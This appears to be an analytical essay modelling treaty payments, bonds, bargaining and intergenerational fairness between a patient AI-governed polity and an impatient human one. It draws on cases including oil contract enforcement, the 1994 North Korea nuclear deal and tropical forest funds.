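Anything A gives H above the floor should come early. An extra payment worth 1 to H today costs A 1 if A pays now. If A waits until next period, it has to pay 2.5, which costs it about 2.4 in today's terms. A could pay H 30 units on signing and still gain from the agreement, provided H then kept to the deal for 0.4 per period. At 32 units, A would only break even.

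*Contracting with discretionary bonuses* (2025) finds a similar pattern in a model of work and pay. As the agent becomes more impatient, the principal tends to add a signing bonus to the later rewards that keep the agent working, at least when the agent has relatively poor alternatives.

Large early payments also attract parties that don't intend to comply for long. *A Theory of Contracts with Limited Enforcement* (Martimort, Semenov and Stole, 2015) describes a "take-the-money-and-run" strategy, in which a seller with secretly high costs trades large volumes at high prices early on and breaches later. If H's δ were really 0.3, H would need 0.8 per period in arrears, but it might still accept a contract at 0.4 to collect the signing payment and then breach immediately. A could limit the damage by keeping the signing payment small and paying the rest after several periods of restraint, but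 H would value the delayed money much less.

Early payment can also support an agreement in which only the patient player cooperates. Fong and Surti (2009), in *The optimal degree of cooperation in the repeated Prisoners' Dilemma with side payments*, allow players with different discount factors to pay each other in a repeated prisoner's dilemma. When the gap in patience is large enough, the best agreements take this form, with the impatient player repeatedly paying the patient one.

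In the restraint game, A could restrain in every period while H breached and paid A 4 units each time. H would be willing to pay because it would keep 1, as much as it would get from mutual breach. In return, A could give H 4 units at the outset. H would be as well off as if A paid it 0.4 per period in arrears, and A's average would rise from 2.6 under that arrangement to 3.8. The early payment does no harm here because H never has to hold back from a tempting action. H only has to keep paying for A's restraint, which benefits H in the same period.

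This deal is better than mutual restraint if only the two parties' payoffs count. But H would settle space at full speed, and the payoffs leave out any harm to other polities or future generations.

### Escrow and bonds

A could deposit its payments in escrow with a third party, which would release them to H after verifying restraint. A fund of 8 units earning about 5.3% per period could pay H 0.4 per period forever. This would protect H if A stopped wanting to pay. In the running example, A's patience already makes the promise credible, so escrow would add little. It would be more useful if A's δ were below 0.6 or if H suspected A had a better alternative.

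Escrow can't make H more patient. However secure the account, H values money due in three periods at about 6% of its face value. The contract would also have to specify what happens to the money after a breach. Returning it to A would give A a reason to accuse H falsely. Sending it to an unrelated third party would remove that reason, though A would lose its deposit whenever H cheated.

A bond, which is H's own money deposited in advance and forfeited if H breaches, can succeed where a fine would fail. Chou and colleagues note that, without a court, no penalty can exceed what the agent expects to gain from continuing the relationship, since the agent would otherwise refuse to pay. H gains 2 by breaching but values the future benefits of mutual restraint at only 1.33, so it would rather walk away than pay a fine large enough to deter it. With a bond, a custodian already holds the money and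 doesn't need H's consent to enforce the forfeit.

The bond works only if H gets it back quickly. Suppose H must make a new deposit at the start of each period. If the custodian returns the money almost immediately after H has shown restraint, a deposit of 0.67 is enough. If H has to wait half a period, the deposit must be about 1.7. If H has to wait a full period, no deposit is large enough, because each return arrives just as the next deposit falls due. An H that always complies then never gets to spend the money, so it would lose nothing by forfeiting it.

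To stay restrained, H would need a permanent bond to pay it about 0.4 per period in interest. At 5.3%, that would require a deposit of roughly 8 units, and H would never agree to make it because H values the income at less than 1. A could put up the money instead, but the arrangement would then be much the same as A's escrow fund.

Binding deposits from both sides could sustain restraint even if neither side is patient. Suppose A and H each deposit 2 units, and each receives the other's deposit if it shows restraint in that round. A party that breaches while the other restrains gains 2 units from the breach but doesn't receive the other's 2-unit deposit, so it is no better off. When both restrain, the payments cancel out.

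Charness, Fréchette and Qin (2005) tested a similar mechanism in the laboratory. Players first made binding commitments to pay their counterparts a chosen amount for cooperating, then played a prisoner's dilemma knowing those amounts. Cooperation was much more common when players could make these commitments. In theory, though, mutual defection remained a possible equilibrium in these games even with suitable payments, so cooperation still depended on players expecting it from each other.

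The experimenters could guarantee the payments, whereas A and H would need a custodian that both trusted. The custodian would have to keep the money out of their reach and judge whether each had complied, though it wouldn't have to force either to do anything. An outside enforcer would do both jobs, but A and H don't have one. A bank in a third country could keep modest sums out of their reach. A deposit large enough to influence a major power would be much less secure, because that power might find it worthwhile to threaten the bank or its host government.

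## What has happened when payment had to keep a government to its word?

Payment has helped keep some governments to their agreements, but there is little evidence about the role of patience, and the payer sometimes failed to deliver what it had promised. The most systematic evidence comes from the oil industry, where Western companies lost the outside enforcement they had relied on in the late 1960s and had to give host governments a reason not to seize their property. Three agreements between states, one with North Korea and two about tropical forests, show how elections and legislatures can affect a promise of payment.

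### Oil companies without gunboats

Until the late 1960s, the United States, Britain and France sometimes used force to protect their companies' contracts abroad. After Iran nationalised its oil industry in 1951, for example, Britain and the United States obstructed its exports, and their intelligence services later backed the coup that overthrew its prime minister. Decolonisation and the Vietnam War then made such interventions unpopular. In *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement*, Paltseva, Toews and Troya-Martinez (2026) date the change to 1967, when the three powers' military interventions fell from about 2.4 a year to 1. Seizures of foreign companies' property across all industries soon rose from around 15 a year to 40.

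Paltseva and her co-authors studied how oil companies responded. Their data cover 7,450 oil and gas fields in 75 countries. The fields were owned by 144 multinational firms and began production between 1960 and 1999. For each field, they counted the years it took to produce 66% of its 35-year output. A higher number means the company held production back. The average was about 14 years in countries with strong legal and political institutions and 16 in countries with weak ones.

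Geology, oil prices or new technology could also slow production. The study therefore uses a triple-difference design, which combines comparisons of fields started before and after 1970, countries with weak and strong institutions, and firms from the three powers and from elsewhere. If the loss of military protection caused the delays, they should have grown mainly among firms from the three powers in countries with weak institutions. The table shows how much longer the delays became in those countries, relative to countries with strong institutions, for fields started between 1960 and 1980.

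| | Extra delay in production | Extra delay in first tax payment |
|---|---|---|
| US, British and French firms | 4.0 years | 5.0 years |
| Other multinational firms | 0.5 years (could be zero) | 3.1 years (could be zero) |
| Triple difference | 2.0 years | 2.7 years (could be zero) |

The triple difference also adjusts for anything else that affected a particular firm or country at the time, so it doesn't equal the gap between the first two rows. Firms from other countries had already been delaying production before 1967, so the American, British and French firms were catching up with competitors that had never had the same protection. The evidence on taxes is weaker because other firms may have started paying later too.

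Host governments also received a larger share of the rents (the revenue left after costs), up by about 20 percentage points relative to countries with strong institutions. This would be expected if companies had to give governments more to lose, but also if governments bargained harder once nobody was threatening them. The share rose even on fields whose contracts predated 1967, and in the study's model, the yearly share can move in either direction when enforcement weakens.

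The January 2026 draft put the revenue lost to the delays at more than $1 billion per country each year. The March version, Toews, Paltseva and Troya-Martínez's *The Geoeconomics of Contract Enforcement* (2026), puts it at a quarter of a billion dollars, largely offset by the governments' higher share.

Some protection returned after the Iranian Revolution of 1979, as the United States stationed troops in Oman (1980), the United Arab Emirates (1982) and Qatar (1994) with those governments' consent. The researchers found that fields that began production just after the troops arrived had shorter delays than those that began just before, and that the governments' share of rents fell. Three countries are too few to prove much, but the change was in the direction the theory predicts.

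All of this concerns enforcement rather than patience, since the model gives the company and the government the same discount factor and the study doesn't measure either party's. The study's data also record what the companies produced, not what their contracts promised, so some of the delay may have been caution rather than part of a bargain. The results still fit the back-loading theory better than they fit a policy of early concessions. They can't show which works better, because the study measured how companies timed production and payments, not which timing best protected them from seizure.

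A could start small in the same way if it supplied H with reactors or chips, but a pause on settling space involves no deliveries for A to withhold.

### Fuel and reactors for a nuclear freeze

In October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze reactors that the United States suspected of being part of a secret weapons programme. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, North Korea would in return receive two power reactors less suited to making bombs, and fuel oil until they were ready. The non-profit NTI reports that 150,000 tons of oil was due by October 1995 and 500,000 tons a year after that. The two countries also agreed to reduce trade barriers and open liaison offices in each other's capitals.

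The oil arrived year by year while international inspectors watched the frozen plants, so it was fairly close to payment in arrears. The reactors were a much larger reward, due around 2003, and the deal staged them so that neither side had to deliver everything first. North Korea had to account for all its nuclear material before it received the reactors' key components, and to finish dismantling the frozen plants by the time both reactors were complete.

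KEDO, the international consortium that carried out the deal, says the United States agreed to finance and build the reactors, but South Korea and Japan paid for most of the construction, while the United States paid for much of the oil. President Clinton had made the deal without a vote in Congress, but he needed Congress's help to carry it out, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994* stresses. Less than three weeks after the signing, Republicans, many of whom disliked the deal, won control of both houses.

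The United States performed poorly from then on. Oil deliveries often ran late, most American trade restrictions stayed in place until 2000, and the liaison offices never opened. Builders poured the first concrete for the reactors in August 2002, only months before one of them was supposed to be running.

North Korea kept its plutonium plants frozen for eight years, but it was also working on uranium enrichment, another route to a bomb, at places the inspectors weren't watching. The payments depended on what inspectors could see and bought restraint only there. In October 2002, officials from George W. Bush's new and more hostile administration confronted North Korea about enrichment, and KEDO stopped the oil from December. Within weeks, North Korea had expelled the inspectors and announced that it was leaving the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. As in Sri Lanka in 1963, the government had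 little left to lose once the payments stopped. KEDO abandoned the half-built reactors in 2006, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon that October.

This failure is hard to blame on an impatient recipient. Kim Jong Il led North Korea throughout. Turnover makes governments less patient, and it happened in the United States, the payer, where first Congress and then the presidency changed hands.

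### Norway and the Amazon

Brazil set up the Amazon Fund in 2008 to raise money for protecting the rainforest. Norway was by far the largest donor, giving about $1.2 billion over the next ten years. It paid for emission cuts Brazil had already made. Brazil's space research institute measured each year's forest loss from satellite images, and a committee of scientists checked how far emissions had fallen below the average for an earlier decade. Brazil could then ask donors for $5 per tonne of carbon dioxide avoided.

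Jair Bolsonaro became president in January 2019, and his government dissolved both that committee and the one that set the fund's priorities. In August, Norway withheld a payment of about $33 million. Annual forest loss in the Brazilian Amazon rose from about 7,500 square kilometres in 2018 to 13,000 in 2021. Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva restored the fund on his first day back in office, in January 2023, and Norway resumed its support. By 2025, annual forest loss had fallen below 6,000 square kilometres.

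Norway's money may have had little influence on either the Brazilian government that appeared to break the agreement or the next one, which appeared to repair it. Forest loss had already fallen by more than half between 2004 and 2007, before the fund existed. The payments averaged roughly $120 million a year, which is small for a country of Brazil's size, and they went to conservation projects rather than the national treasury, so a president who didn't value those projects had little to lose. Bolsonaro's government left more than half a billion dollars unspent in the fund. Suspending the payments didn't change its policy, and a government that cared about the forest returned only after an election.

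Norway was a dependable payer by comparison. It kept supporting the fund through two changes of government at home, and withheld money only after Brazil dismantled the fund's oversight arrangements. The United States was less dependable. President Biden pledged $500 million to the fund in 2023 but had announced only $100 million of it by late 2024, shortly before Donald Trump returned to office and cut foreign climate aid.

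### A forest fund that hasn't paid anyone yet

Brazil launched a much more ambitious scheme, the Tropical Forest Forever Facility, on 6 November 2025. It would invest a large sum and pay countries out of the profits instead of relying on yearly donations. WRI's *Financing nature conservation tropical forest forever facility* describes the original plan, in which $25 billion, mainly from governments, would protect $100 billion from other investors against losses. The facility would buy bonds that paid more than it owed its backers, leaving $3 billion to $4 billion a year for forest countries. It resembles the fund that A might place in escrow for H, except that its income depends on financial markets, so a country could protect its forests and still receive little after a bad year for bonds.

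The Tropical Forest Forever Facility would pay countries for preserving forest after satellites had confirmed that it was still standing. According to SWP's *The Tropical Forest Forever Facility and Its Role in International Forest Finance*, it would pay up to $4 a year for each hectare of standing forest and deduct $400 or $800 for each hectare cleared. A country that cleared 0.2% of its forest in a year would therefore lose 20% of its payment at the lower penalty and 40% at the higher one. Mongabay's *Brazil launches fund tying forest cash to steep deforestation penalties* (2025) reports that "even small increases in deforestation" could cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

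Carbon Brief's *COP30 could Brazil's tropical forest forever fund help tackle climate change* summarises draft rules that require a country to keep its deforestation rate at or below 0.5%, averaged over three years, to qualify. Averaging prevents a single bad season from disqualifying a country. But it could also let a government permit a burst of clearing and leave office before the country loses its eligibility.

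So far the main obstacle has been raising money from the payers. As of 12 November 2026, the facility had pledges of $7.8 billion against a target of $10 billion for the year, according to Carbon Brief's *Forest funding pledges fall short* (2026). About $4 billion of that depended on other contributors. Norway would lend up to $3 billion only if the total reached $10 billion by the end of the year, and Indonesia would invest $1 billion only once Brazil had contributed. The UN climate talks that ended later in November brought two newly announced contributions, which Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) counted as part of the "scant new funding" for food systems and nature.

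The facility's backers are now seeking $50 billion for a first stage rather than the full $125 billion. At the same rate of profit, $50 billion would pay at most about $1.60 per hectare across the same forests.

The institutions are further along than the money. The TFFF (2026) announced that an interim board representing seven governments, including Brazil, Norway and Indonesia, adopted a charter on 22 July. Koop (2026) reports in *Fondo para proteger los bosques tropicales cumple un año* that the World Bank will hold the money and that operations should begin in 2027, but that nobody expects a payment to a forest country before 2028. Negotiators have not yet agreed how to penalise damage that falls short of clearing a forest.

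Elections have affected this scheme too, in both directions. Indonesia told the November summit that it had been waiting for Lula's re-election, which he won in October against Bolsonaro's son Flávio. Britain declined to invest when the facility was launched, but it changed prime minister in July 2026 and announced a £400 million investment in September (Department for Energy Security and Net Zero, *Investment boost for climate action and forest protection*, 2026). The government described this as acting as "an investor instead of a donor", according to Argus Media. Once a government has made a loan that lasts decades, its successors should find it harder to stop the payments than to cancel a yearly donation.

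### Who carried the risk

None of these three schemes gave a government a lump sum in return for years of future restraint, so they don't test the prediction that such a payment would fail. Perhaps donors avoid such payments because they foresee this. The scheduled oil deliveries to North Korea came closest to advance payment, since nobody could take the oil back after a breach. But the United States and its partners could and did stop the next delivery.

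Payment in arrears limited what the payers could lose. When Bolsonaro's government abandoned the Amazon Fund's rules, Norway had paid only for reductions that Brazil had already achieved. The recipients bore the risk. North Korea froze its plants within weeks and waited eight years for reactors it never received, and a country that protects its forests now cannot be sure what the new facility will pay in 2028. In the running example, H can trust A to pay because defaulting would lose A so much in later periods. Real payers, however, have had to win elections and get budgets through legislatures. An AI-governed polity would be a safer debtor only if it kept its promises through changes in its own systems and in whoever controlled them.

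Norway may have paid reliably because it is patient, or because it is rich and the sums were small for it. North Korea might have cheated because it discounted the future heavily, because it badly wanted a bomb, or because it no longer expected to get the reactors. Nobody measured any of these governments' discount factors, and the cases differ in almost everything else that matters, including the stakes, the quality of inspection and the reliability of the payer.

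Better records wouldn't entirely solve this problem, because a strong temptation can look exactly like impatience. H, with a δ of 0.4, needs a payment of 0.4 per period in arrears to keep its word when a lone breach yields 5. A party with a δ of 0.6 would need the same payment if a lone breach yielded 7. Delaying the payments by a full period would reveal the difference, because H would then need 1.0 and the more patient party only about 0.67.

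The forest facility may eventually provide better evidence because it would apply one payment rule to as many as 74 countries, some with much more stable governments than others. Researchers could compare how those governments respond, though they would have to account for how much each country could earn by clearing its land.

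## Which side gives up more, and who within it pays?

In the running example, the patient side, A, gives up more in each period because it has to compensate H for staying restrained. Standard bargaining theory predicts nearly the opposite, with the patient side taking almost everything. Both can be true because H won't keep an agreement that gives it too little, and A's bargaining strength leaves H with hardly more than that minimum. Within H, people not yet born may lose the most, if today's government sells benefits that would have been theirs.

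### Why patience should win the larger share

In the economist Ariel Rubinstein's 1982 bargaining model, two parties take turns proposing how to divide something, and neither gets any of it until one accepts the other's offer. As Binmore, Osborne and Rubinstein explain in *Noncooperative Models of Bargaining* (1989), each side offers the other exactly what the other could get by refusing and making the next proposal. Refusing therefore gains nothing, so the two agree at once.

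Suppose A and H are dividing 1 unit and make one offer per period. Let a be the share A claims when it proposes, and h the share H claims when it does. A has to leave H as much as H would get by waiting a period, and H has to do the same for A:

1 − a = δ_H·h and 1 − h = δ_A·a.

Solving the pair gives a = (1 − δ_H)/(1 − δ_A·δ_H), which is 0.6/0.62, or about 97%. If H proposes first, A still gets 92%. As the gap between offers shrinks, it stops mattering who goes first, and A's share approaches

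r_H/(r_A + r_H),

where r is the rate at which each side discounts over time. A's rate is about 0.05 per period and H's about 0.92, so A gets 95%. In this model "it always pays to be more patient", as Binmore and colleagues put it.

The result is just as lopsided if each side loses a fixed amount per period of delay instead of a fraction of the prize. The side that loses less per period then takes everything if it proposes first, and everything except its own loss for one period if it proposes second. A government facing an election may be closer to this case, since it loses something if it has no deal by election day, whatever the deal is worth.

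### A minimum that bargaining can't push through

An agreement raises the joint payoff in the restraint game from 2 to 6 per period, a gain of 4. If A took 95% of the gain, it would get about 4.8 per period and H about 1.2. But H needs at least 3.4 per period to comply, so it would breach in the first period and the whole gain would disappear.

The two sides can therefore bargain only over payments that both would honour, which run from 0.4 to 1.8 per period when A pays in arrears. A rough way to combine the two results is to apply Rubinstein's shares to that range. H would get 5% of the 1.4 units between its ends, so the payment would be about 0.47, leaving H with 3.47 per period and A with 2.53. This is only an illustration, because it treats 3.4 as what H would have if the talks failed, when H would in fact have 1.

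Andersson handles this better in his model of two firms with different discount factors negotiating a cartel. The firms alternate offers as in Rubinstein's model, but may propose only market shares that both would stick to. The restraint game has the same structure if its gains can be divided freely. To stick to a deal, each party needs a fraction 1 − δ of the 4 units gained, which is 60% for H and 5% for A. When A proposes first, H would get only 3% based on patience alone, so A offers exactly the 60% that H needs, a payment of 0.4. When H proposes first, it can use A's slight reluctance to wait to get 62%, a payment of 0.48. The difference between the two payments would shrink if offers were made more quickly.

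H's need for 3.4 works much like a bargainer's option to take a deal elsewhere, as Binmore and colleagues describe it. The option makes no difference unless it is worth more to the bargainer than what bargaining would have produced anyway, and then the bargainer gets only the value of the option.

A more patient H would often do worse. In the table, where A's δ is fixed at 0.95 and A proposes first, H gets the larger of the two shares.

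| H's δ | Share of the gain H needs to comply | Share H's patience would win | Payment per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 60% | 3% | A pays H 0.4 |
| 0.5 | 50% | 5% | None |
| 0.6 | 40% | 7% | H pays A 0.4 |
| 0.8 | 20% | 17% | H pays A 1.2 |
| 0.9 | 10% | 31% | H pays A 0.76 |
| 0.95 | 5% | 49% | H pays A 0.05 |

H does worst when its δ is about 0.82. It is then patient enough for A to rely on it to comply for a small share, but still much too impatient to hold out for a bigger one. Andersson noticed the same pattern in cartels, where a firm that becomes more patient can lose market share.

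These figures assume one predictable outcome, which may not exist. A and H play the restraint game while they negotiate, and Busch and Wen (1995) showed in *Perfect Equilibria in a Negotiation Model* that when the parties play a game between offers, many outcomes, including some with long delays, can be equilibria if the parties are patient enough. This problem doesn't arise in Andersson's cartel, because nobody can earn anything during a price war. It probably does arise in the restraint game, because one side might hold back during the talks while the other breached, in return for better terms later. Binmore and colleagues add that if the prize can be divided only in lumps and both sides are very patient relative to the size of a lump, any division can be an equilibrium. This might apply to rights to individual asteroids.

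With a payment of 0.4, A gains 1.6 per period over mutual breach and H gains 2.4. A still has more at stake because it discounts future gains less. The agreement's present value, calculated with each side's own discount factor, is 32 units for A and 4 for H.

### Whether patient bargainers really get more

The direct evidence is recent and shows a small effect. In *Patience Is Power*, Kim, Lim and Schweighofer-Kodritsch (2024) had 348 people at the University of California, Irvine, bargain in pairs over $50. Measuring each person's patience is unreliable, so the researchers created differences in patience instead. Every rejected offer delayed one player's money by a week and the other's by a month, and both players knew this. Each rejection also carried a 25% chance that the game would end with neither player getting anything.

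The players who faced the shorter delay asked for more, as the theory predicts. In the last five of ten games, their opening demands averaged 54.7% of the money, compared with 51.5% for those who faced the longer delay. About half of all opening offers were equal splits.

The gap of three percentage points is small, but larger than Rubinstein's model would predict for most people here. Someone who discounts at 10% a year barely minds the difference between a week and a month, so the predicted gap would be about one point. The size of the demands fits the theory less well. With a 25% risk of losing everything, the first proposer should have asked for 57% or 58%.

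Two further treatments suggest that the effect came from the chance of being paid immediately. When every payment started a week late, the two groups' demands no longer differed significantly. When both players faced weekly delays but only one could be paid the same day, that player was the weaker bargainer. Present bias can explain these results, but the exponential discounting that A and H use can't.

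Governments that may lose office have the same bias. H's negotiators might therefore get better terms by agreeing at the outset that no benefits will begin until after the next election, because they would then have less to lose by refusing a poor offer. This wouldn't help if H's δ really is 0.4 at every step.

Other evidence is mixed. In an earlier experiment by Manzini, described by Kim and colleagues, proposers learned their opponents' measured discount factors but almost entirely ignored them. A study of more than 25 million eBay negotiations, summarised in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026), found that more patient buyers paid lower prices, though Kim and colleagues consider such field evidence only weakly favourable. *An Experimental Test of Rubinstein's Bargaining Model*, which gave players unequal discount factors, found that learning, rationality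 and fairness affected the outcome and players tended to refuse lopsided offers.

Concerns about fairness could make it harder for A and H to agree. The obvious fair division is 3 each, but H won't comply with it. A's negotiators would have to defend a deal that gave H more because H was less reliable. If they insisted on equality, there would be no agreement. If both sides instead looked for a fair point within the workable range, they might settle on the middle, a payment of 1.1, which would leave A with 1.9 and H with 4.1.

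AI negotiators seem to respond to patience much more strongly than people do. Liang and Xu (2026), in *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, ran 9,840 negotiations between language models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba, acting as buyer and seller. Both agents knew the discount factors, which accounted for 90% of the variation in how they divided the gains, counting only the variation that the experiment's design could explain. The agents nearly always agreed, but took about three rounds where theory predicts 1.25.

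The buyer's share of the gains also depended on the model. When copies of the same company's models bargained with each other, the buyer got an average of 40% with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Two polities that automated their diplomacy could shift the terms of a treaty by switching to another company's models.

Liang and Xu also point out that an agent's patience in bargaining can be set, so a firm that urgently needs a deal can instruct its agent to negotiate as if it had unlimited time. H could do the same, but it would gain little. A negotiator with a δ of 0.95 would win about 49% of the gains when A proposed first, and H already gets 60% because it wouldn't comply for less. To get more than 60%, the negotiator would need a δ above about 0.97, which is higher than A's.

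### Who pays for the inspectors

Restraint also requires continuing spending on things such as satellites, inspectors and a secretariat. Both sides benefit from these whoever pays, so they are a public good. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, studied how funders with different discount rates share the cost of a public good over time. In the simplest cases, the impatient funder pays for everything at first and the patient one pays for everything later.

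Suppose H has set aside 60 units for inspections over two periods and A has set aside 40. Money earns no interest, and each doubling of spending within a period adds the same benefit. On its own, H would spend about 43 units in the first period and 17 in the second. But A will still have money in the second period, so H does better to spend all 60 in the first. A sees that the first period is well funded and saves its 40 for the second. Of the combined 100 units, H would ideally have spent 71 in the first period and A would have spent 51, so the actual 60 falls between their preferences even though they never negotiated.

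Trammell finds that over a longer series the impatient funder has a "first-mover advantage", because it can spend its budget faster and leave a gap that the patient funder will fill. A would then pay for inspections sooner than planned, on top of its payments to H.

A fixed schedule of contributions could prevent this, but H would have to prefer keeping to the schedule at every date. An impatient government can easily agree to a payment due in 30 years, and its successors can easily ignore it. Also, Trammell's funders can spend their budgets only on the public good, whereas a government can spend its money elsewhere, so H might not pay its early share either.

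Requiring everyone to pay the same amount each year would be a mistaken way to fix this. Trammell finds that a patient funder does better following its own schedule than spending as an impatient funder would, and that this advantage typically grows without limit as the patient funder's share of the total budget shrinks towards zero. A small AI-governed polity in a large pact of impatient ones would do best to save while the others spent, and under an equal-payments rule it would lose most of what its money could achieve.

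### Pretending to be impatient, or patient

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, players' measured patience had little to do with how they bargained, but delays that both sides could see affected their demands. If beliefs about patience affect bargaining more than patience itself does, both sides have a reason to manipulate those beliefs.

When A pays for compliance, H gains by seeming impatient. H needs a payment of 2 − 4δ, so persuading A that H's δ is 0.3 instead of 0.4 would double the payment from 0.4 to 0.8. H could in principle claim a δ as low as 0.05, which would raise the payment to 1.8, the most A will pay. H's leaders could do this without lying outright, by pointing to an angry electorate or a fragile coalition, both of which might be real.

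A would often have to pay the higher amount. Suppose A can't tell whether H's δ is 0.3 or 0.4, and a breach would end restraint for good. Paying 0.8 gives A 2.2 per period for certain. Paying 0.4 gives it 2.6 if H complies, but an average of 0.95 if H breaches at once. A should therefore pay 0.8 if it thinks the chance that δ is 0.3 is above about 24%.

*One-Sided Uncertainty and Delay in Reputational Bargaining* describes similar earlier results in bargaining theory, in which a bargainer who is unsure about the other side does as badly as if she were certain of facing the strongest possible opponent. The strong opponent in those models is the patient one, whereas here it would be the one that must be paid the most to cooperate.

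Without payments the incentive is reversed, because A will restrain itself only if it thinks H is patient enough to do the same. *Faking Patience with Tacit Collusion* (Parilina and Tampieri, 2022) models two firms that don't know each other's discount factors and whose temptation to cheat varies between high and low. A patient firm always cooperates, while a mildly patient one cooperates only when the temptation is low. The mildly patient firm gains by appearing patient, because its rival then keeps cooperating in the high-temptation period, when the mildly patient firm cheats.

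Their numerical example carries over almost exactly to the restraint game, where it corresponds to a lone breach that yields 5 in 30% of periods and 3.8 in the rest. A party then needs a δ of at least 0.5 to show restraint in every period, but only about 0.36 to show it when a breach yields 3.8. H's δ of 0.4 is between these thresholds, so H has good reason to pose as a reliable partner until the first period in which a breach yields 5.

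Trust can make full cooperation harder to reach. If each firm strongly believes that the other is patient, a mildly patient firm has more to gain by pretending to be patient, and patient firms know it. In the version of Parilina and Tampieri's example where firms have one period to learn about each other, full cooperation can follow a quiet first period only if the initial chance that a rival is patient is between about 3% and 39%. If the first period is a tempting one, any chance above about 3% is enough, because a mildly patient firm wouldn't cooperate then and so can't pretend. For A, this means that 20 years of good behaviour by H while launchers were expensive would be weak evidence of what H would do once they became cheap.

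H might want to plead weakness to whoever sets the payments and show steadiness to whoever decides whether to trust it, but doing both in public is hard. A's patience may be easier to check. Parilina and Tampieri mention that pricing algorithms can learn about rivals by analysing their code, and H might similarly demand to see A's instructions. But knowing A's exact δ wouldn't help H much. When A proposes first, it offers the minimum that H needs, which doesn't depend on how patient A is.

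### What later citizens of H would lose

So far we have treated H as a single party with one discount factor. In reality, its government makes decisions that affect people who had no part in choosing that government.

Payment in arrears spreads the benefits fairly evenly, because each government of H gets 3.4 for each period in which it shows restraint. A one-off sale benefits A and the government that signs, mostly at the expense of H's later citizens. Suppose H dismantles launchers for a single payment of 1 unit, where it would otherwise have received 0.4 per period in arrears. The government that signs gets 0.6 more than it would have had in that period. Its successors lose payments that would have cost A 7.6 in present value, so A saves 7 after paying the extra 0.6.

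The loan that H could keep if a response took one year has a similar effect. H breaches alone for 20 years and receives 5 a year, then averages 1.25 a year for as long as the agreement lasts. Permanent restraint would have given it 3 a year throughout. Without discounting, H's total falls below what restraint would have given from about year 43, and over the first century H receives 200 units instead of 300. People born in H after year 20 receive only the 1.25 average.

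In the experiment by Agranov and colleagues, the impatient players who made such trades had little reason to worry about the later terms. The chance of continuing after each round was 30%, so there was only a 9% chance that round three would count. Members of a government may also have little reason to worry about later terms, but their country will still face them.

A's residents at the start of the loan also lose, because they get nothing from it for 20 years. If they were human and discounted as fast as H does, they would value the whole loan at about 0.63 per period, less than the 1 they would get without an agreement. An AI system that governed them with a δ of 0.95 would still sign it.

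### Should the government's choice count?

One can reasonably argue that A should respect the choice of H's government. Governments borrow, build and sign treaties on behalf of people who can't yet vote, and they could hardly govern otherwise. Nobody else, including A, has a better claim to speak for H's future citizens. If A refused a trade because it thought H's people were wrong to want things soon, it would be taking over a decision that belongs to H.

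A self-enforcing agreement also gives later citizens some protection, because a future government can leave whenever mutual breach would be better. Under the loan, H's later citizens get 1.25 a year, which is more than the 1 they would get if both sides had breached from the start. But when a response takes one year, H is patient enough to keep permanent restraint without any payment, so a government that chose the loan would be passing up an agreement worth 3 a year to those same citizens.

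Early benefits can also reach later generations. If H could turn its extra 2 units a year into money and invest all of it for 20 years, a return of about 3.2% a year would cover the later shortfall forever. But a government that discounts at 9% a year would rather spend the money, and one that saved it all would gain nothing for itself from the deal.

The case against begins with the fact that the people who would bear the loss have no say. A loss of 1.75 a year is no smaller for someone born in 2090 than for someone born in 2030, and neither chose when to be born. A person's preference for having good things early is a much stronger reason to give that person good things early than to take them from somebody else.

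H's citizens may not share their government's impatience. Where that impatience comes from the risk of losing office, even present voters might reject the sale if asked. A vote wouldn't settle everything, because voters also differ in patience. Matthew Jackson and Leeat Yariv proved in 2015 that a collective decision rule must either follow one person's time preferences or produce plans that the same rule will later want to revise. So H's future voters might well regret the sale even if their patience was distributed exactly like that of the voters who approved it.

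Being able to walk away protects H less once it has dismantled its launchers or A has claimed most of the nearby asteroids, because H would then fare worse if both sides broke the agreement. Binding contracts of the kind Moorhouse and MacAskill imagine would remove this protection altogether. In models of lending that go back to Becker (1980) and Ryder (1985), the most patient people can end up with almost all the wealth, simply because they consume less and save more. If a contract could hold H to its debts for ever, H's descendants might have very little left and no right to renegotiate.

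On balance, the objections seem stronger for irreversible sales than for payments in arrears, because with arrears the government that accepts the restraint also receives the money. H could limit the damage by requiring a second vote after an election before it gave anything up permanently, or by putting the proceeds in a fund for later governments. But an impatient government has little reason to adopt either rule.

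Whether A wants these terms also depends on why it is patient. Its AI system may be patient because it wants its own polity to prosper in the distant future, or because it cares equally about everyone who will live then. In the first case, A benefits from giving up 1 unit to get 7 from H's later citizens. In the second, it values those citizens' welfare as much as its own citizens', so it has no reason to want the discount.

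## Could the patient side rely on threats, waiting or force instead?

Threats influence an impatient party only if punishment would come quickly, so A would do better to invest in faster detection than to plan harsher punishments. Waiting might make A far richer than H, but it would also weaken A's reasons to keep its promises. Force tempts a patient party more than an impatient one, because a patient party values a permanent end to the payments more. In the running example, though, A would have to be very confident of winning for force to be worthwhile.

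### Threats that arrive too late

A's worst threat within the restraint game, permanent breach, falls 0.67 units short of deterring H. A could try to make up the difference with a threat from outside the game, such as a trade embargo. An embargo that took effect one period after H's breach would have to reduce H's payoff by about 1.7 units. The required loss rises to 10.4 units if the embargo takes effect after three periods, and to 65 after five. For a party as patient as A, a loss of only 0.86 units after five periods would have the same deterrent effect.

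Responding sooner is much more effective. If A could notice a breach and respond in five years instead of ten, H's discount factor per period would rise from 0.4 to the square root of 0.4, about 0.63, and H would keep the agreement without any payment. A would then get 3 per period instead of the 2.6 left after paying H 0.4 in arrears. This saving has a present value of 8 units, so A should spend at most that much on the satellites and inspectors needed for the faster response.

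H has a reason to obstruct them, since it would lose its payments. But it values those payments at only 0.67 units in total, so A could get its consent by paying any single sum between 0.67 and 8. Satellites would be safer for A than inspectors, whom H could later expel, as North Korea did.

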